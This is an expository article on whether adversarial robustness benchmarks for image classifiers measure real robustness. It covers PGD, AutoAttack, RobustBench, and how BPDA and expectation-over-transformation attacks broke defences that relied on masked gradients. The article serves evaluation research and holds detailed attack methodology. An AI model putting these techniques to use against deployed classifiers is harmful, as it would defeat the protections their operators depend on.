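# Do gains on fixed perturbation benchmarks reflect real adversarial robustness?

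## How robustness to perturbations is scored

An adversarial robustness benchmark measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer when its input has been altered to cause an error. Most of the vocabulary comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. The tester limits how large the alteration may be, runs an attack (a procedure that searches for a damaging alteration within that limit) and reports the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. Researchers compare defences by this score and usually take a rise in it as evidence that a defence works. The score can also rise because the attack missed damaging alterations, and even an accurate score covers only the alterations that the limit allows.

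An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, had correctly labelled "panda". The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy "gibbon" (both labels appear in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

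Goodfellow et al. explained why tiny perturbations can fool a classifier. A classifier multiplies many input values by weights and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A photograph can have more than a hundred thousand input values, so the shift can be large even though no single change is visible. A later account attributes the vulnerability to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but are imperceptible and unstable. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) still builds on that account.

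Robustness to random noise is different from robustness to an attacker, because random noise rarely lines up with the weights in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, and it got 86.2% of adversarial images wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### Threat models and budgets

A robustness score means little unless the tester specifies a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

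The goal may be any wrong answer at all, or one in particular: someone who writes malware wants the detector to call it harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. For images, the capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. Two norms dominate:

- **ℓ∞** is the largest change to any one pixel value. With ε = 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may move by up to 8 steps, and all of them may move at once.
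- **ℓ2** is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square every pixel's change, add them up, take the root. An attacker can concentrate an ℓ2 budget on a few pixels or spread it thin.

Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2/255 each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255, but none by more. Each budget allows changes that the other does not, so a score under one does not carry over to the other.

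An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box, where they have the model and all its parameters, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker. They borrow this rule from cryptography, where designers assume the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only the key secret.

With the threat model fixed, the quantity of interest is robust accuracy. For a classifier f, test images x with correct labels y, and a budget ε in norm p:

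> robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for **every** δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Testing every allowed perturbation is infeasible. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives up to 17^3,072 candidate images. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

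So testers search. When an attack finds a δ that changes the label, the matter is settled for that image: anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and see the error. When the attack finds nothing, either no such δ exists or the search missed it, and the failed search cannot tell these apart. If an attack breaks 40 images out of 100, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be 60%, and it could be zero. Every score measured by attack is therefore an upper bound. (Certificates, mathematical guarantees that no change within the limit alters the answer, give a lower bound, often far below the truth.)

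More random sampling does little to reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an opponent who searches deliberately may find one quickly. They therefore ask the designers of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of that particular defence.

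### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard. It relies on the loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In training, developers adjust the model's weights to bring the loss down. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. For an ℓ∞ budget it goes like this:

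1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds, check whether the label has changed and, if there is time, restart from another random point.

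In symbols, with Π for the projection and xᵗ for the image after t rounds:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, its value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The panda picture came from an older shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε.

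To test how well PGD searches for adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They then used PGD for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks.

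That conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained their way, but it is not a safe assumption for every defence. PGD relies on gradients to find adversarial examples, and some defences have useless gradients even though adversarial examples remain nearby, a problem called gradient masking.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 so many published defences had been broken by better attacks that outsiders could hardly tell which ones worked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. It uses a fixed step size, which people often choose badly. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make it fail. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer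 can accidentally cause this by multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant, which changes none of the model's decisions but stops the attack from working.

Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε to explore. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

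**APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Write z for the raw class scores, z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third highest of them, and z_y for the score of the correct class:

> DLR = − (z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the fraction, so inflated scores no longer make the attack fail. AutoAttack runs a targeted version, with a slightly different denominator, that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

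**FAB** searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to another class. The tester then checks whether that change fits the budget. FAB uses gradients of the model's raw scores and works in some cases of gradient masking.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein's results show why all four are included. The figures below are the percentages of images that CIFAR-10 models from four teams, led by Mądry, Atzmon, Pang and Xiao, still classify correctly under ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

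| Model by | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

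The Pang model has a true robust accuracy of zero, but it looks almost invulnerable when tested with APGD-CE alone. On the Xiao model, FAB achieves nothing, and random search, the crudest method, does best.

AutoAttack gave a lower score than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models from recent papers. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, the two scores differed by 0.03 points, and the developers had used PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

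A good attack can perform poorly if it is badly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks across a range of budgets, scoring each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD reached 90.9% of that standard, while another library's version reached 26%.

### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as the common test and assuming a white-box attacker. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a thousand-class collection of larger photographs. ImageNet also needs its own preprocessing rule because its models take images at different resolutions. The maintainers chose these budgets from the existing literature so that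 no perturbation within them should change an image's correct label.

A new RobustBench entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the maintainers test themselves. The model must have gradients that are not zero everywhere, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test handles them reliably. RobustBench's results therefore don't cover such defences.

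Each entry has two scores, one from AutoAttack and the lowest that anyone has obtained with any attack. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 edition, these were 66.58% and 66.56%, so other attacks had barely improved on AutoAttack. For the Xiao model, however, AutoAttack cut the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, and the maintainers then cut it to 7.4% by rerunning Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of the one AutoAttack uses. A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a warning sign, since an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

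### Fresh attacks, stored inputs and random corruptions

RobustBench fixes the budget and the recipe but computes new altered images for each model. Many other tests store one set of altered inputs and run every model on it. A public list of harmful prompts for testing a language model's filter is one such set. These tests take little computation and are easy to repeat. But nobody designed the inputs to fool the particular model being tested, and the difference can be large. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues attacked it directly kept more than 64% against weaker attacks that had no direct access to it. Developers can also train on a stored set or on similar inputs.

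Corruption benchmarks have no adversary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best known one, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test images, including noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. A program generated the damaged images without reference to any model, and they are stored as fixed files. The score is an average over all 75 combinations, whereas robust accuracy uses the worst δ for each image, so a model can do well on ImageNet-C and still have terrible robust accuracy.

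An average like this can also improve for reasons unrelated to robustness. Error on ImageNet-C fell by about a quarter on Hendrycks and Dietterich's scale between AlexNet, a 2012 network, and the later ResNet-50. But error on undamaged pictures also fell, from 43.5% to 23.9%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much the damage added to a model's errors, they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

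The benchmark's rules discourage training on its own corruptions, and developers turned to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving out the exact test corruptions is not enough, because other alterations can resemble them. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture, for instance, produces something much like motion blur. They built a second set from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and set the difficulty so that an ordinary model did about equally badly on both (58.1% error on ImageNet-C, 57.7% on the new set). Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches during training, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C, to 49.3%, but by only 1.1 points on the new set, to 56.6%. AugMix, which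 mixes a wider range of alterations, kept more than half of its gain on the new set. Augmentation remains a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

### Overestimation and limited scope

A robustness score can mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is overestimation, where the score is above the model's true worst-case accuracy within the stated threat model. The Xiao model's score fell from 52.4% to 7.4% only because the search improved. Overestimation also distorts comparisons, because it inflates some models' scores far more than others. In Croce and Hein's table, a model by Wang and Zhang had a reported score of 66.9%, and one by Carmon and colleagues had 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, the first fell to 26.9% and the second to 59.5%, so the first model's 4.4-point lead became a 32.6-point deficit.

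A score has limited scope when it is right for its threat model but the threat model leaves out attacks that matter in use. Someone who wants to fool a camera can rotate the object, change its colours or put a sticker on it, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers none of these. A malware author can rewrite a program as heavily as they like, as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but think it almost certain that a model which fails against tiny changes will also fail against a more realistic attacker. Croce and colleagues likewise describe robustness to small perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient". On this view, a low score is much stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable in use than a high score is that it is robust.

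To show that a robustness score is an overestimate, a critic has to use perturbations that the defence is claimed to withstand. If the claim covers ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues hold that only an adversarial example within that length breaks it. An example found under a different norm may be useful to know about, but it falls outside the claim. A better attack under the same budget corrects an overestimate by lowering the score. A score can also be accurate but limited in scope, and then a different test is needed to find out whether the robustness extends further. Patch Gaussian's 49.3% was an accurate measurement of error on the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, but a test on ten other corruptions showed that little of the gain carried over.

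## Input transformations that hid the gradient

An adversarial perturbation consists of thousands of tiny changes that add up only because each one has the right sign for its place in the picture. In 2017 several teams proposed resizing, compressing or smoothing the picture before it reached the classifier, so that the changes would no longer line up with the weights. This preprocessing usually took little computation and could go in front of almost any network, and at first it seemed to work very well.

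### Five transformations and a random resize

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five kinds of preprocessing on ImageNet pictures, with a ResNet-50 network as the classifier:

- **Cropping and rescaling.** Take 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a picture of 224 by 224, enlarge each to full size and average the predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** Round each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256.
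- **JPEG compression**, at quality 75 out of 100.
- **Total variance minimisation.** Discard about half the pixels at random, then compute the smoothest picture that still roughly fits the rest.
- **Image quilting.** Rebuild the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, each taken from a store of a million patches cut from clean photographs. No pixel in the result comes from the attacker.

In their first test, the attacker had the network and all its parameters but did not know about the preprocessing. Without preprocessing, the attacks nearly always succeeded. With cropping, the network classified 40–60% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with at most 76% of clean ones. Total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. The scores rose sharply when the team also trained networks on transformed pictures. A network trained on quilted pictures withstood 80–90% of attacks designed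 against the ordinary ResNet-50. The best combination of transformations and network scored 70–72% against each of four attacks, compared with 75% on clean pictures. When the attacker had the retrained network but still did not know the transformation, up to half of the attacks failed.

Guo and colleagues' best defences were total variance minimisation and quilting. They thought these worked best because both are random and hard to differentiate, which means that an attacker cannot easily calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. They expected a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) to be a weak defence, because an attacker can compute a gradient through it. They wanted a defence that would work even if the attacker knew about it, but the attacker did not use that knowledge in any of their experiments.

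A second team, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), relied on randomness alone in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. They enlarged each picture from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of a picture and requires no retraining. On pictures that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, the two random steps lowered its accuracy by only 2.7 points.

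Xie and colleagues did test attackers who knew about the defence. The table below gives the percentage of attacked pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly with the random steps in place. The fast gradient sign method changes the picture in one large step. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack use many small steps to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| What the attacker aimed at | Fast gradient sign, ε = 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
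|---|---|---|---|
| The network without the random steps | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| The network with one fixed size and position | 51.8 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| The network with 21 sizes and positions at once | 32.8 | 81.3 | 62.9 |

The last row should have caused some worry, because an attack aimed at just 21 of the 12,528 versions lowered the Carlini–Wagner score by more than 34 points. Nothing suggested that the score would stop falling if the attack targeted more versions. Xie and colleagues wrote that an attack on all the versions was "computationally impossible" and might never converge.

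### A competition with stored attacks

The random resizing also did well in an outside test, a competition that Google Brain ran at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the event. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The final round had 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong answer, 65 designed to cause a particular one, and 107 defences.

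The organisers first ran every attack on 5,000 secret pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, and stored the results. Then they ran every defence on all the stored pictures. No attack could send a query to the defences it would face, so attackers built their pictures against networks of their own and hoped that the same pictures would fool others, a property known as transfer. The score was an average:

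> defence score = share of all (attack, picture) pairs that the defence classified correctly

Xie's team put random resizing and padding in front of an adversarially trained network and came second with 92.4%. The same network without the random steps scored 77.3% and came 56th. The winners, who scored 95.3%, also preprocessed the input, using a second network trained to remove adversarial noise. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the training examples came from 14 kinds of attack. A plain median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks took fourth place with 91.2%.

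After the competition, the organisers also scored each defence against the attack that hurt it most. The winner's score fell from 95.3% to 11.8%, and the score of Xie's team fell from 92.4% to 25.2%. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from the team in 24th place. Even these figures overstate robustness, because the attacks were designed without access to the defences.

They also overstate robustness when different attacks succeed on different pictures. Suppose one attack fools a defence on the first 50 pictures out of 100 and a second attack fools it on the other 50. The defence scores 50% on average and 50% against the worst attack, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on every picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends taking the worst attack separately for each picture, which gives a score of zero here.

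A small experiment in the paper by Xie and colleagues shows how little it takes to do well on stored adversarial images. They attacked networks that took images of 330 by 330 pixels, then enlarged the finished adversarial images to 331 by 331 and classified them again. The enlargement was neither random nor secret. It raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8% on the Carlini–Wagner images and from 2.6% to 99.4% on the DeepFool images. Accuracy rose less on images from the one-step attack at ε = 10/255, from 36.4% to 51.0%.

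This is better evidence that the adversarial pictures were fragile than that resizing is an effective defence, the conclusion Xie and colleagues drew. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the line between two classes, and almost any disturbance can push the picture back. An attacker who knows about the resizing has no reason to stop there. Ordinary resizing is differentiable, as one of the attack teams in the competition pointed out, so the attacker can include it in the gradient calculation and attack the 331-pixel version directly. A stored set of pictures rules out this response, so any defence that differs a little from the networks the attackers practised on will gain points, whether or not it puts any adversarial example out of an attacker's reach.

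The competition scores are still valid, but their scope is limited. Kurakin and colleagues said that preprocessing defences fail against an attacker who knows about them, but can be effective against one who does not and cannot send queries. The 92.4% score applies only to the second situation. The rules of a later contest, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), partly addressed this limitation by letting attackers query a model up to 1,000 times per picture and requiring the model to give the same answer to the same picture every time.

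### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues refuted the white-box claims. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to an attacker with full access but gave no mathematical proof. These included the defences from Guo's and Xie's teams. Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye's team calls obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, staying within the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen.

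Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking. A network can develop masked gradients by itself during training. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated" for cases where the design of the defence makes the problem unavoidable, and they found three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because some step is not differentiable or because rounding errors in the computer swamp the calculation.
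- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to nothing or grow without limit, because the defence passes its output back through a network many times.

Their results were as follows. The ℓ2 budgets here are root-mean-square changes per pixel, not the length of the whole perturbation.

| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
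|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Input transformations (Guo) | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
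| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST (digits) | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the picture with a similar one that a generative model considers more natural, an idea that later returned with diffusion models. Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy under their attack. That figure is weak evidence of robustness, because they found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version blocked some of them only because it reconstructs pictures imperfectly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both use adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up, although the claimed accuracy for the cascade version was only 16%.

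Some of the broken defences had also been combined with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% in this combination, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. Its developers had generated their training examples with an attack that the encoding defeated, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

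### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is something that should not happen if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
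- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The published results already contained some of these signs. Adversarial images made on a different network cut the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%. In the table from Xie and colleagues, the one-step attack beat both multi-step attacks in every row. That result justified further testing, although the comparison was not quite equal because the multi-step attacks looked for small changes and did not use up the same budget.

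Athalye and colleagues say that the list of symptoms may miss cases, so a defence that shows none of the five may still have masked gradients.

### Replacing the step that has no gradient

Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. An attack on a neural network has two halves. In the forward pass the computer runs the picture through the model and gets a loss. In the backward pass it works back from the loss to the pixels to find out how each one should change. A step such as rounding causes trouble only in the second half. BPDA therefore uses the real defence going forward and a substitute going back:

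1. Run the picture through the real preprocessing step g and then through the classifier f.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss backwards through f as usual, as far as the output of g.
3. In place of g, use a differentiable function that behaves much like it, and carry the gradient through that.
4. Change the picture a little in the direction found, keep it within the budget and repeat.

For most preprocessing the substitute can be very simple. A denoiser is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing. In symbols, for a picture x̂:

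> gradient of f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x̂)

Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, but the errors tend to average out. The forward pass still has to use the real g. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times weaker on thermometer encoding.

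In an artificial example, a classifier adds up 100 pixels, 55 with weight +1 and 45 with weight −1, and gives the correct answer when the total is above zero. Every pixel is 0.30, so the total is 55 × 0.30 − 45 × 0.30 = 3. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.06. As a defence, the developer rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before adding.

Rounding turns everything from just above 0.25 to just below 0.35 into 0.3. A very small change to a pixel therefore doesn't change the total, so the gradient is exactly zero and plain gradient descent stays where it is. Random starting points hardly help, because a pixel placed at random within the budget has a one-in-six chance of rounding to something other than 0.3, and these changes mostly cancel out. The total typically moves by about 0.4, but the attacker needs it to move by more than 3. A tester who relied on this attack would report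 perfect robustness.

An attacker using BPDA treats rounding as if it did nothing, but only in the backward pass. The gradient is then the list of weights, so the attacker lowers the 55 pixels and raises the 45. After two steps of 0.02, the pixels are at 0.26 and 0.34, which still round to 0.3, so the total stays at 3. The third step moves them to 0.24 and 0.36, which round to 0.2 and 0.4. The total drops to 55 × 0.2 − 45 × 0.4 = −7, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

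Without rounding, the same change would have moved the total by 100 × 0.06 = 6, to −3. With rounding, it moves the total by 100 × 0.1 = 10. The defence looks perfect but makes the classifier easier to fool, because the attacker now needs to change only 31 pixels instead of 51.

The numbers in the example favour the attacker. With a budget of 0.04, no pixel could leave its rounding interval, so the defence would work where the unrounded classifier would fail. Real pictures have pixels at many different values. If those values are spread evenly, a budget of 0.06 lets the attacker push 60% of the pixels over an edge in the desired direction, and each of those moves by 0.1. The average shift is 0.06, the same as without rounding. So in the typical case, rounding hides the gradient but neither helps nor hurts this classifier.

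Thermometer encoding is a more elaborate kind of rounding. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its developers had designed an attack for it, which left a model without adversarial training at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation in the backward pass and cut accuracy to 1% with half the perturbation budget.

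### Averaging over the random choices

BPDA is no help when the defence makes a new random choice every time. A gradient computed for one size and position of the picture may be wrong for the next. For these cases Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, or EOT, which aims at the average result over all the random choices. The calculation is simple because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With t for a random transformation and E for the average over all of them:

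> ∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]

At each step the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a handful of random transformations, in the same way as the defence does.
2. Apply each to the current picture and compute the gradient through the transformation and the classifier.
3. Average these gradients, and change the picture in that direction.
4. Draw new transformations for the next step.

This answers the objection that nobody could attack 12,528 versions at once, because the attack needs only a random sample of them. Xie and colleagues used the same 21 versions at every step, so their attack found changes that worked on those versions but not on others. If new versions are drawn at each step, the attack has to find changes that work in general.

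Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful only if the defended classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Even by that standard, their attack cut accuracy under Xie's defence to 0%, while the strongest attack the defence's developers had reported left it at 32.8% with a larger perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues could also make the classifier give any answer they chose, every time.

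The same tools defeated all five of Guo's transformations. EOT was enough for cropping, and BPDA was enough for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Attacking total variance minimisation and quilting took both. At the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest defence fell from over 60% to zero. The developers told Athalye's team that quilting might do better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked. That may be true, but the defence would then depend on the attacker's ignorance.

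The two sets of results therefore had different problems. The 32.8% figure was meant for an attacker who knew about the random steps, but it was an overestimate, since a better attack under the same conditions brought it to zero. Most of Guo's figures were for an attacker who did not know about the preprocessing. They may well be right, but they apply only to that attacker. It was wrong to infer that a transformation with no usable gradient would also stop an attacker who knew about it.

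### Adaptive attacks on later defences

After 2018 it became normal for developers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of new defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. The developers had used the right tools, but badly or on the wrong part of the defence.

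ME-Net resembles total variance minimisation: it drops pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its developers had attacked it with BPDA, but had not averaged over the random choices at each step. Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack and found 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, in line with the published result. Averaging over 40 random masks per step lowered accuracy to 15%. The version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Training on reconstructed pictures did provide some robustness, since the network kept about 10% accuracy under attack with the preprocessing removed, and an ordinary network keeps none.

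Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was meant to destroy the gradient. In each layer it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a 0.1% change in the input can make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of each picture. Their attack reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had again undone the adversarial training it was supposed to improve.

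Gradient masking can also be accidental. One team combined many small classifiers with an error-correcting code and reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. They took the drop as proof that they had no masking. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the ten classes apart. Two operations in the code, an exponential followed by a logarithm, caused the masking. They cancel out mathematically but corrupt the gradient when a computer evaluates them. Without them, and with a more careful attack, accuracy fell below 5%.

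The most instructive case may be a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training, because Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to be robust. It uses a separate detector for each class, it has no obvious masking, and its developers had written a sensible adaptive attack. In one version of the defence, the developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. It could do that by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

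Their advice follows from cases like these:

- Keep the attack as simple as possible, and add complications only when the simple version fails.
- Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing, unless one part is clearly the weak point.
- Choose a loss that always brings the attack closer to success when it rises.
- Try attacks without gradients as well.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against an attack that works on that defence.

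They also ask developers to use only adaptive attacks in the main evaluation and to put results from standard attacks in an appendix. They advise against copying the thirteen attacks as templates, arguing that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

This argument also applies to automated tests, including AutoAttack. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. In two of those cases, it only partly broke a defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. RobustBench's entry rules avoid some of this difficulty by excluding defences with random outputs, which would keep out the strongest defences of both Guo's and Xie's teams.

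Adaptive attacks are limited by the skill and patience of whoever designs them, and there is no rule for when to stop. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the number of steps and trying ten random starts gained them only one more percentage point. They took this and the simplicity of the defence as reasons to think they were close to the true figure, but the original developers had also had reasons to think their own figure of 55% was close.

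## Image resolution and the size of the attack budget

Resizing images can change a robustness score even under an optimal attack, because it changes which perturbations the budget allows. For most ImageNet networks, the budget ε applies to the resized photograph. An attacker can alter four times as many values in a 448 by 448 pixel input as in a 224 by 224 one. Whether the same ε then makes the attacker stronger or weaker depends on the norm.

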